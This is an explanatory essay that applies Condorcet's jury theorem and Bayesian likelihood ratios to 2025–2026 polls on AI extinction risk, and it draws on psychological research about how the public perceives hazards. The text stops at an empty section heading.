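# Condorcet jury reasoning and whether majority belief in AI risk is evidence

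## The argument from a poll majority, and what the polls found

An argument from majority belief concludes that a claim is true, or at least more likely to be true than it would otherwise seem, because most people believe it. Philosophers have long discussed such arguments under the Latin name *consensus gentium*, the agreement of the peoples, mostly in connection with belief in God. In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet brought mathematics to the subject with what later writers call his jury theorem. Under the theorem, a large group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote will almost always be right if its members are each right more than half the time and err independently.

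Polls in 2026 found that most Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and that most saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Specialists disagree about how large the danger is. The polls bear on that disagreement only if majority belief is evidence about whether a claim is true. Otherwise they only record public opinion, which may still matter a good deal to politicians.

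### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people accept the extinction claim, the claim that AI could cause human extinction.
2. On questions of this kind people do better than chance: each person is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one.
3. People make up their minds separately, so that one person's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another is.
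4. Therefore the extinction claim is probably true.

The argument uses Condorcet's theorem to get from its premises to its conclusion, and the theorem needs all of those premises. If people do worse than chance, the majority tends to be wrong. The majority view may also be little more than the opinion of whoever wrote a television programme, if that is where everyone in the majority got it.

People who cite the polls seldom write out all four lines of the argument. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, an article for the technology news site Futurism, reported a September poll on the risk that AI destroys humanity and ended by saying that "Americans largely agree that the threat is real". This wording implies that the danger is a fact the public has recognised. A reader who accepts it because of the poll has gone from line 1 to line 4 without examining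 the premises in between.

A second case is harder to classify. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) pairs the same poll with a call by Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes" on AI until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. One can read the pairing as a democratic argument that representatives should act because voters are worried. That argument depends only on premise 1, but taking the 63% as a reason to expect the harm itself also requires premises 2 and 3.

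Someone can also agree with the majority while giving its opinion no weight. In *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, an Android Central column, Jerry Hildenbrand discussed a 2025 poll in which most respondents said it was likely that AI will destroy humanity. He thought that ordinary people do not fully understand the technology, which comes close to denying premise 2. Yet he said he would have answered much as they did, for his own reasons: scammers and propagandists already use AI to do damage, and he expected them to do worse.

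### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

A fact is evidence for a claim when learning the fact should raise the odds of the claim. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in four means odds of 1 to 3. How far the odds should move depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the fact is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

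new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman in a windowless office thinks there is a one in four chance that it is raining. A colleague walks in with an umbrella. He carries it on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The odds of rain rise from 1:3 to 3:3, and she should now think rain is as likely as not. If he carried an umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it would tell her nothing about the weather.

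The same test applies to a poll majority. It is evidence that AI is dangerous if such a majority would be less likely to form in a world where AI was safe. If people would give the same answers in either world, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the majority is not evidence, however many people answer. A ratio above 1 makes the majority evidence, though perhaps weak evidence. For example, someone who gives the extinction claim a 1% probability and then learns a fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise that probability to just under 3%. A person can therefore accept that the majority is evidence for the claim and still reject line 4, which says that the claim is probably true.

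Both probabilities in the ratio depend on what exactly the respondents affirmed, and here the polls differ a great deal.

### What the pollsters asked

The largest recent majority comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Fourteen per cent were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The concern about AI therefore covers at least these two dangers, and most respondents probably understand the extinction claim to include both.

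Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had asked about the size of the risk in a poll for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. About 15% gave none of these answers. The first three groups total 63%, which both articles round to "about two thirds".

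CBS News published its own survey that same week in *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harm is much broader than extinction, since an AI agent that emptied somebody's bank account would also have acted on its own to harm a person.

The magazine The Argument got a very different result in early summer, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In its poll, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

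The last two polls are from autumn 2025. As part of a broader survey, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked American adults to rate the likelihood of statements about the future of AI. One of these, as listed by Android Central, was "AI will destroy humanity", which 53% called somewhat or very likely. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked what would happen without proper safeguards, and half of its respondents thought significant harm to humanity very likely in that case.

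| Poll | Dates | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, margin of error ±2.2 points | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
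| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, ±3.1 points | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, ±2.2 points | Significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | Half say very likely |

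Differences in what the pollsters asked about explain the figures more simply than a change in opinion does. Opinion may have moved during the year these polls span, but if that were the only cause, belief in the end of humanity would have had to halve between October and June and then more than double by September.

### Possibility, concern, probability and prediction

Pollsters can ask whether AI could cause human extinction, whether respondents are concerned about it, how probable it is, or whether it will happen. Anyone who predicts extinction must think it likely, and anyone who thinks it likely must think it possible, but the reverse doesn't hold. So we should expect fewer people to agree with stronger claims, and a majority for a weak claim is very little evidence of how many people believe a strong one.

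"Could" is the weakest version. Taken strictly, AI could cause human extinction if the chance is anything above zero, even one in a million, so a person who thinks the danger negligible and a person who thinks it overwhelming should both say yes. A majority would then say yes whether the danger was large or tiny, which puts the likelihood ratio of that result for a large danger close to 1. But few people use the word so strictly. Someone who says that a dog could bite means it as a warning. YouGov (2026) got nearer to this everyday sense on 10 September by asking the British public whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". "Realistic" excludes the one-in-a-million reading, but respondents must still decide for themselves how likely a realistic prospect has to be, and one may set the threshold at one in fifty while another sets it at one in three.

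The Quinnipiac question uses "could", "potentially" and "threaten" in a row, and each word softens the claim, since even a real threat may come to nothing. Respondents did not have to affirm even this weakened claim, because the question was about their concern. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a person could be very concerned while feeling almost sure that it will not happen. Other people take the risk seriously but give it low priority. The Argument found that 27% of voters called extinction likely, but that 25% thought AI could drive humanity extinct and did not rank it as an important issue. That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues.

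Some questions about concern don't produce a majority either. YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were, against 45% who were not. Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will, yet this share is 32 points below Quinnipiac's. The wording may explain much of the gap, since YouGov's "will cause the end of" is much stronger than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten". When the question named AI, a majority of liberals (61%) but not of conservatives (44%) were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. On Public First's question about risk, asked in the same month, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

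That question comes closest to asking about probability, and whether it shows a majority depends on the cutoff. Sixty-three per cent saw a risk that was moderate or worse, 37% saw one that was at least "significant", and 17% chose "almost certain". The scale used words, not numbers, so two people who both answered "moderate" may have had 2% and 40% in mind. The top answer is also ambiguous. Landymore describes these respondents as almost certain that AI "could" wipe us all out, which they could believe while thinking that it probably will not.

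In The Argument's poll, 27% called extinction likely and 73% did not. Some of the 73% may have had no opinion, and declining to call extinction likely is weaker than calling it unlikely. Still, anyone who infers a real risk from a 63% majority should be ready to infer from this larger majority that extinction is not the likely outcome. The two conclusions are compatible, because a public that saw an appreciable danger with a less than even chance of coming true would produce both results. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's argument, that would be the jury's verdict.

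In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of respondents rated the statement "AI will destroy humanity" as likely, a narrow majority with a margin of error that reaches down to 49.9%. Their other ratings suggest that they used "likely" loosely. Android Central reports that 61% called it somewhat or very likely that AI will "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both statements likely. These people came close to contradicting themselves if "likely" meant "more probable than not", but they were consistent if "somewhat likely" meant something like "has a fair chance", because a person can give 40% to each of two rival outcomes. On the second reading, the 53% thought that AI has a fair chance of destroying humanity, without predicting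 that it would. This looser sense may also explain part of the gap between this result and The Argument's 27%.

The Bryson Gillette question was about the chance of significant harm if nobody builds proper safeguards. A respondent who put that chance at 80%, but the chance that nobody builds them at 10%, would have been in the half that gave the alarming answer. Yet this scenario would contribute only 8 percentage points to her overall probability of significant harm, far from "very likely".

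Headline writers have tended to change the wording of poll results. International Business Times changed "concerned" in the Quinnipiac release to "fear" in its headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Futurism changed "at least a moderate risk" to "terrified", and Android Central's subheading changed "somewhat or very likely" to a claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. The Argument's headline instead weakened "likely" to "could". Someone who knew the polls only from the stronger headlines might well suppose that most Americans predict human extinction, which none of these polls found.

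### A version with a right answer

Condorcet's theorem applies when voters all answer the same yes-or-no question and that question has a correct answer. "I am concerned about AI" does not qualify, because each respondent who says it is describing herself, and all of them can be right whatever AI goes on to do. "AI could cause human extinction" has a correct answer, but read strictly it is so obviously true that no vote is needed to establish it. The prediction "AI will cause human extinction" also has a correct answer, but the polls show no majority for it, so premise 1 is unsupported.

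The remaining claim is that the chance of AI causing human extinction is at least some stated threshold. One in ten is a convenient threshold because a person who accepts it has to take the danger seriously but need not expect extinction. The claim has a correct answer only if some probabilities fit the available evidence better than others, so that someone who says one in a million can be mistaken even if humanity survives. Philosophers dispute whether evidence ever supports a single right probability, but a threshold claim can have a correct answer without one, as long as all the reasonable probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold.

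The jury theorem and its premises about competence and independence are therefore most useful when applied to this threshold version, in which "AI is dangerous" is shorthand for "the chance of extinction is at least one in ten". This is also the version to compare with beliefs that rest on common consent in other disputes, because it is the strongest one that a majority may hold. Results about averaged estimates need no threshold, since they use the percentages people give.

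No pollster in the table asked the public the one-in-ten question. Public First came closest by asking about destroying humanity, though some respondents may have taken that to include a ruined civilisation with survivors. If none did, and everyone who answered "significant" or "almost certain" had at least a one-in-ten chance in mind, that accounts for 37% of respondents. Premise 1 would then hold only if more than half of the 26% who answered "moderate" also meant at least one in ten.

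## Condorcet's jury theorem applied to a poll

According to the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, Laplace was the first to prove Condorcet's jury theorem formally, in 1812, 27 years after Condorcet published it. Scholars then forgot it until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about whether real groups meet the theorem's conditions. Applying the theorem to an actual poll gives a good reason to think they don't.

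### The theorem and its proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for an odd number of voters, so there are no ties. Every voter has the same competence, a probability p greater than one half of answering correctly, and voters err independently.

It follows that the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and that this probability tends to 1 as the group grows without limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call the first claim growing reliability and the second infallibility.

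In *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, Siscoe considers three jurors who each have a 60% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little better than one juror alone. With 25 such jurors, the figure is 84.6%.

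Adding two jurors to the three shows why extra voters help. The new jurors can change the verdict only if the vote was 2 to 1 and both side with the minority. There is a 28.8% chance of a wrong 2–1 verdict and a 36% chance that both new jurors are right, so they correct a wrong verdict 10.4% of the time. There is a 43.2% chance of a right 2–1 verdict and a 16% chance that both are wrong, so they overturn a right verdict 6.9% of the time. The net gain is 3.5 percentage points, so five jurors reach the right verdict 68.3% of the time. The same reasoning works for a jury of any size. The ratio of corrected verdicts to wrongly overturned ones is always p to 1 − p, so every extra pair of voters helps as long as p is above one half.

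Infallibility follows from the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in many coin tosses settles towards the coin's probability of landing heads. Independent voters of equal competence behave like tosses of a coin that lands "right" with probability p, so the share who are right settles towards p. If p is above one half, that share almost always exceeds one half in a large enough group, so the majority is almost always right.

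When p is only slightly above one half, the group must be large for its majority to be reliable. Among n voters, the share of right answers typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 51% competence and 1,001 voters, that is 1.6 percentage points. Because p is only one point above half, the majority is wrong about a quarter of the time. With 10,001 voters, the typical difference is half a point, and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time.

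| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.60 | Majority right if p = 0.51 | Majority right if p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 49% |
| 25 | 85% | 54% | 46% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.99% | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.99% | 98% | 2% |

If each voter independently has a 49% chance of being right, every extra pair of voters makes the majority less reliable. Hawthorne calls jury theorems "two-edged" for this reason in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, a defence of majority voting as a way to find good policies. It would be very hard to tell whether a person is right 51% or 49% of the time, yet the majority in a group of 10,001 such people would be right 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

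Real voters also differ in competence. If their average competence settles above one half, the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that adding voters may not always make the majority more reliable. For example, when a specialist who is right 90% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 55% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time. A poll gives every respondent one vote, so a large poll isn't automatically more reliable than a few well-informed people.

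### From a vote to the odds

The figures in the table apply before anyone votes. For a jury of 1,770, the size of the Yahoo/YouGov sample, the majority has about an 80% chance of being right at 51% competence. But someone reading a poll already knows how the vote went and wants to know how far it should move her odds. List (2004) derives the answer from Bayes' theorem in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*.

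Suppose the question is whether AI is dangerous, in the one-in-ten sense, and that each person has competence p whether it is or not. If AI is dangerous, each person says yes with probability p. If it isn't, each says yes with probability 1 − p, because a yes is then a mistake. A single yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p). A single no has a ratio of (1 − p)/p, which exactly cancels one yes. Independence allows us to multiply all these ratios together, and after the cancelling we have:

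likelihood ratio = (p/(1 − p))^(yes answers − no answers)

For a given competence, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin in number of people, not on the percentage or the size of the group. List compares a 12-member jury that votes guilty unanimously with a 1,000-member jury that votes guilty by 507 to 493. The narrow majority is stronger evidence because its margin is 14 votes, compared with 12 for the unanimous jury. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 130 for the unanimous jury and 292 for the larger one.

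Condorcet himself had found that the margin matters, and in most of his later work he described a majority by its margin, such as eight or twenty votes, rather than as a proportion such as two thirds. His formula left out the starting odds, which amounts to assuming that both answers are equally likely before the vote. List puts them back, so a sceptic and a believer can each apply the same ratio to their own odds. Yes and no votes cancel one for one only if people are as good at recognising danger as they are at recognising safety. If they are not, the margin alone no longer determines how strong the evidence is.

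### The Yahoo/YouGov poll as a jury

Yahoo/YouGov gave respondents four answers, from "very likely" to "not likely at all", and no "not sure" option. Everyone who answered therefore had to take a side, and 53% said it was likely that AI will destroy humanity while 47% said it was unlikely. Among 1,770 adults, that is about 938 against 832, a margin of 106. Some respondents were probably guessing, since 13% chose "not sure" when the previous question, on whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, offered that option.

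To treat the result as a verdict on whether AI is dangerous, we have to assume that everyone who said "likely" had at least a one in ten chance in mind and that everyone else had a smaller one. The likelihood ratio then depends entirely on p:

| Competence | Likelihood ratio for a margin of 106 | New probability for someone who began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1/70 | 0.014% |
| 0.501 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
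| 0.51 | 70 | 41% |
| 0.53 | 340,000 | 99.97% |
| 0.55 | 1.7 billion | Over 99.9999% |

At 51% competence, the poll would be strong but not overwhelming evidence. List calculates that at this competence, someone who starts at 1% needs a margin of 115 to reach even odds and 230 to become 99% sure. The poll's margin of 106 falls just short of even odds. The ratio is also sensitive to rounding, since a published figure of 53% could mean anything from 52.5% to 53.5%, which gives ratios from about 34 to about 142.

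At 55% competence, someone who had put the chance that AI is dangerous at one in a million should be more than 99.9% sure that it is after reading the poll. A likelihood ratio of 1.7 billion is about as strong as the evidence that a coin has two heads after 31 heads in a row. But Yahoo/YouGov asked this question in the middle of a long survey that also covered trick-or-treating and the World Series. It isn't credible that the answers settled a matter on which specialists disagree after years of work.

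Larger margins produce absurd ratios at lower levels of competence. In Public First's poll of 2,064 adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 22% saw a very small risk or none. If "moderate" counts as at least a one in ten chance, the margin is about 846 people, and the ratio at 51% competence is about 500 trillion.

The formula can also give near-certainty in opposite directions. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, 27% called extinction likely. Suppose that only 40% called it unlikely, that the rest had no opinion, and that "likely" again means a chance of at least one in ten. Votes against AI being dangerous then outnumber votes in favour by about 391. At 51% competence, this margin multiplies the odds against danger by about six million, whereas the Yahoo/YouGov result multiplies the odds in favour by 70. Differences in wording may well explain why the polls disagree, but a reader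 who applied the formula to each separately would reach strong and opposite conclusions.

Polling everyone would make this worse. The United States has at least 250 million adults, so a 53–47 split would be a margin of at least 15 million people. At 51% competence, the likelihood ratio would be a number about 260,000 digits long. But the Yahoo/YouGov margin of error reaches down to 49.9%, and if that were the true share, the ratio would favor the opposite conclusion by a number thousands of digits long. The calculation would make AI look certainly dangerous or certainly safe depending on a few million people near the middle, many of whom might have answered differently on another day.

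Because the mathematics is valid, these absurd conclusions must come from a false premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about jury theorems that end in infallibility, which one might see as "arguments against their own premises". But showing that the respondents did not judge independently, or that they are not each right 55% of the time, would only show that 1.7 billion is the wrong likelihood ratio. It would not show that the right ratio is 1, let alone that AI is safe. If the same majority had called the end of humanity unlikely, the formula would have given equally implausible odds of 1.7 billion to 1 in favour of safety.

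### Which side of one half

One way to keep independence and still get a believable ratio is to suppose that people are barely better than chance. At a competence of 0.501, the Yahoo/YouGov ratio is only 1.5. But by the law of large numbers, independent voters with that competence should split almost evenly. With 1,770 of them, a correct majority of 53% or more would occur less than one time in a hundred. Public First's result is far harder to explain. Setting aside other answers, 74% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and 26% saw a very small one or none. The chance of such a split among independent voters at 0.501 is practically zero.

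So if the model is correct, the vote share in a large poll shows roughly how far p is from one half, but not whether p is above or below it. Suppose that 70% of the people with an opinion say yes. Either AI is dangerous and people are right 70% of the time, or it is not dangerous and people are right only 30% of the time. Each person says yes with probability 0.7 in both cases, so a poll of any size cannot distinguish them. The Yahoo/YouGov result fits a competence of 0.53 if AI is dangerous and 0.47 if it is not. Assuming 0.53 gives a ratio of 340,000 in favour of danger, while assuming 0.47 gives the same ratio against it.

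A reader therefore has to judge the public's competence independently of the poll, since she cannot infer it from the vote. Suppose she is 75% confident that people's competence on this question is 0.53 and 25% confident that it is 0.47, and that these probabilities don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, she should expect a vote of about 53% yes with a probability of about 75%, and about 47% yes with a probability of about 25%. If it isn't, those probabilities are swapped. A 53% yes vote then has a likelihood ratio of about 75/25, or 3, rather than 340,000. This raises her probability that AI is dangerous from 1% to about 3%. If she were 90% confident that competence was 0.53, with the other 10% on 0.47, the ratio would be 9 and her probability would rise to about 8%.

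Adding respondents barely raises these ratios. A larger sample would help her tell a 53% vote from a 47% vote, but 1,770 people are already enough for that if they judge independently. She would still have to decide whether the public tends to be right about AI. Her answer limits how much evidence any poll can give her, and the limit is the same for a sample of 1,770 as for the whole country.

Dietrich and Spiekermann report a general argument that competence should be above one half, because a voter who discovers that she is usually wrong can start giving the opposite answer and become usually right. This argument works well for a weather forecaster, who finds out every evening whether it rained. It is much weaker for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody has had a series of those to check. If most people are mistaken about the danger from AI, in either direction, they may have no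 way to notice.

### Why huge groups are not infallible

The same ceiling undermines the claim that huge groups are infallible. A huge group can be certain of getting the right answer only if there is no chance that its members are less than 50% likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that huge groups are infallible "untenable", even as an approximation to how large democracies perform, and Dietrich and Spiekermann want theorists to drop it altogether.

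Dietrich and Spiekermann's main objection is that a group's verdict can be only as good as its members' information. They imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in the security camera footage. Jurors who watch the footage carefully will tend to convict him, and a jury of a thousand is even more likely to convict him wrongly than a jury of twelve. If evidence misleads jurors this way in one trial in twenty, even an enormous jury will be right only about 95% of the time.

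Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the answer. A jury could learn everything there is to know from the evidence about a crime, interpret it perfectly, and still be wrong about whether the defendant is guilty. Logic does settle the answer to an unproved mathematical conjecture, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a majority of mathematicians voting on one could still be wrong, since the considerations they find persuasive may mislead them all.

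The claim that the chance of extinction is at least one in ten is more like the conjecture than the trial, because the evidence as a whole can settle it even though the future is uncertain. But a poll respondent has seen only a small part of that evidence and may misread that part. If millions of people have seen the same part and misread it in the same way, polling more of them will not correct the mistake.

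A group might come close to infallibility in one setting, where each member runs a separate experiment. Suppose many chemists do this to find out whether a liquid contains a certain molecule. Each additional chemist brings new information, and the errors of separate experiments tend to cancel out. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the liquid's acidity could upset all the tests at once, and then no number of chemists would be enough.

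Respondents to a poll about AI are much further from this ideal. Although 58% of the Yahoo/YouGov sample had first-hand experience with an AI chatbot, using one to answer a factual question or draft an email is a poor test of whether some later system could kill everyone. Most people have to judge that from a limited stock of other people's published reports and arguments, so an extra respondent mostly adds another reading of the same material.

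Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by proving a jury theorem from weaker premises, which allow that a group may face misleading evidence. Under those premises, larger groups are still more likely to be right than smaller ones, but the probability levels off below 1.

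## What it means to be better than chance about AI danger

A poll cannot show whether its respondents are competent, so evidence of their competence has to come from elsewhere, such as how well people have judged other dangers. In 1974 and 1975, psychologists in Oregon collected evidence of how well people judged causes of death, for which official statistics already gave the right answers.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues gave people 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year. The subjects were 111 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the psychologists considered among the best-informed citizens in town. On average, the students were right 71.3% of the time and the League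 members 76.8%.

Jurors who are right 76.8% of the time easily meet Condorcet's requirement of being better than chance. If 77 people each had an independent 76.8% chance of being right about every pair, their majority would be wrong less than once in 100,000 questions. But the League's majority was wrong about 15 of the 106 pairs, and the students' majority about 19. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 23% of the League members and 20% of the students thought strokes killed more. Appendicitis killed twice as many people as pregnancy, childbirth and abortion did, and only one League member in ten got that pair right.

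### Which questions to count

People can be better than chance across many questions and far worse than chance on one of them. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that writers on the theorem often switch between competence across a class of questions and competence on a particular question. Over a natural class, such as all criminal trials, he thinks most people are right more often than wrong, because cases with misleading evidence are the exception. But deciding whether to trust a particular verdict requires knowing how competent the jurors are on that case.

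Dietrich argues that an observer can hardly ever know whether jurors are better than chance in a particular case, because to tell whether the evidence is misleading she would first have to know the right answer. If an innocent defendant cries out "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, she can see that nearly every juror will vote to convict, but not that they will be wrong. Similarly, she can see that films, news stories and arguments make AI look dangerous, but she can't tell whether they are misleading without first knowing whether AI is dangerous.

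Alternatively, we can treat the AI question as one draw from a larger class and ask how often majorities are right within that class. The League's majority was right about 91 pairs and wrong about 15. If the AI question were a random draw from questions like these, a majority verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 6, and someone who began with a probability of 1% should raise it to just under 6%. This is modest evidence, and its strength doesn't depend on the size of the majority or on any assumption about independence.

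The question of whether AI is dangerous belongs to many classes. It is a question of fact, and people get most everyday questions of fact right. It is also a question about whether a new technology is safe, on which their record is mixed. And it resembles past predictions that the human race would soon end, all of which have failed. The mathematics does not determine which class to use, so a writer can make the public look wise or foolish by choosing the class to suit. A narrow class contains cases more like AI, but fewer of them have a known answer. New technologies that alarmed people are probably the fairest comparison, since they involve the same public and the same sort of judgement, and we now know whether some of them were dangerous.

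### Two ways to be right

A person can be wrong about whether AI is dangerous by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and someone who rarely makes one of these mistakes may often make the other. Competence therefore has two parts, the probability that a person says "dangerous" if AI is dangerous and the probability that she says "not dangerous" if it is not. These are her conditional competences, and her overall competence is their average, weighted by how probable each state of the world is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the version of the theorem used in most of the literature requires voters to be better than chance in both states. A judge, for example, must be more likely right than wrong when the defendant is guilty and also when he is innocent.

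If 90% of a public called every new technology dangerous, the public's competence would be 90% when a technology was dangerous and 10% when it was safe. If four in five of the technologies were dangerous, its members would be right 74% of the time on average, about as often as the people in the Oregon study. But their alarm would carry no information, because they would be just as likely to call a technology dangerous when it was safe. The likelihood ratio would be 90 divided by 90, or 1, however many of them a pollster asked.

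Real people probably respond to the facts a little. Suppose that each person, answering independently, has a 70% chance of calling a technology dangerous if it is and a 60% chance if it is not. If a poll then finds that 61% of people call a new technology dangerous, that clear majority is evidence that the technology is safe, because 61% is close to the 60% expected for a safe technology and well below the 70% expected for a dangerous one.

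To put a number on this, note that each yes has a likelihood ratio of 70/60, or about 1.17, while each no has a ratio of 30/40, or 0.75. A no moves the odds almost twice as far as a yes, on a logarithmic scale, because it is the more surprising answer from a public that is usually alarmed. With 100 respondents, the ratios multiply out as follows:

| Yes answers out of 100 | Likelihood ratio for danger |
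|---|---|
| 53 | 1/211 |
| 61 | 1/6 |
| 63 | 1/2.5 |
| 65 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 9 |

The evidence favours danger only when slightly more than 65% say yes. If half of all technologies were dangerous, each member of this public would be right 55% of the time overall. A reader who put 55% into the formula based on the margin of votes would wrongly take the 61% majority as strong evidence of danger, because that formula assumes people recognise danger and safety equally well.

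A minority can be evidence of danger for the same reason. If 30% of people call extinction likely when the danger is real and only 10% do so when it is not, then the 27% who did so in The Argument's poll are evidence for the danger. So it matters very little whether a poll result is above or below one half. The reader needs to know how many people would have said yes if AI were safe.

### How people judge hazards

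Psychologists have studied how people judge hazards for half a century, and some of their findings bear on that false-alarm rate. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans each cause killed in a year. The estimates rose with the true figures, but not steeply enough, so people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. According to *What do we know about communicating risk*, a medical review, people overestimate causes that kill fewer than ten Americans a year by nearly a factor of 100, and underestimate major causes such as heart disease by nearly a factor of 10. If they treat AI the same way, they will overstate a tiny chance of catastrophe and understate a large one. Their answers would then differ less between a safe world and a dangerous one than they should, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 but not below it.

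A better-known conclusion from the same study is that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and murder, because the news is full of them. That would be a reason to discount fear of AI, which is also a dramatic danger. But the original psychologists never tested the pattern statistically. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested it on their American data and on two later studies from Germany and Switzerland that used the same causes of death, using Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing two hypotheses. The American data favoured the pattern by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss data each pointed the other way, and the three together favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about 7 to 1.

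The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people seem to have corrected for this, since their estimates followed the number of deaths they could recall among people they knew. This is good news for public competence in general, but it doesn't help much with AI. Someone who has read too many reports of murders can notice that none of her friends has been murdered. She can't check what she has read and watched about human extinction against her own experience, because none of her friends would have died of it yet, whether or not AI will eventually cause it.

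People also consider more than deaths when they call something risky. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and others found that people's ratings of technologies varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond the control of those exposed, and unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) repeated the work with 382 people and 24 activities, nine of them contemporary additions. They found the same two dimensions in the averaged ratings, but only modest support for them in individual answers.

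AI extinction would score very high on both dread and unfamiliarity. It would kill everyone, few of the victims would have had any say, and nothing like it has happened before. All of this is true whether its probability is one in two or one in a million, so people who respond mainly to these qualities will be alarmed either way.

Public views of radiation show how far these qualities can pull judgement from the facts. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reports that the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays and radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky.

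How much people like a technology also affects how dangerous they think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a study of attitudes to AI, notes that researchers have found this pattern for many technologies, with people seeing useful ones as safer and risky ones as less beneficial. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found this inverse relationship to be very strong. But a technology can be both useful and dangerous, as AI that could outthink its makers might well be. If people call AI dangerous partly because they dislike it, their answers will change when AI becomes more or less likeable, even if the danger hasn't changed.

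Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) argued in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that lay people's views of risk are reasonable and in some ways richer than those of experts, who tend to count deaths. A person who minds a catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths, or a danger imposed on her more than one she chose, hasn't made a mistake. This is a good defence of the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI, but a weaker reason to treat their concern as a judgement on whether the chance of extinction is at least one in ten, because dread and unfairness don't affect that chance.

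### The public and scientists

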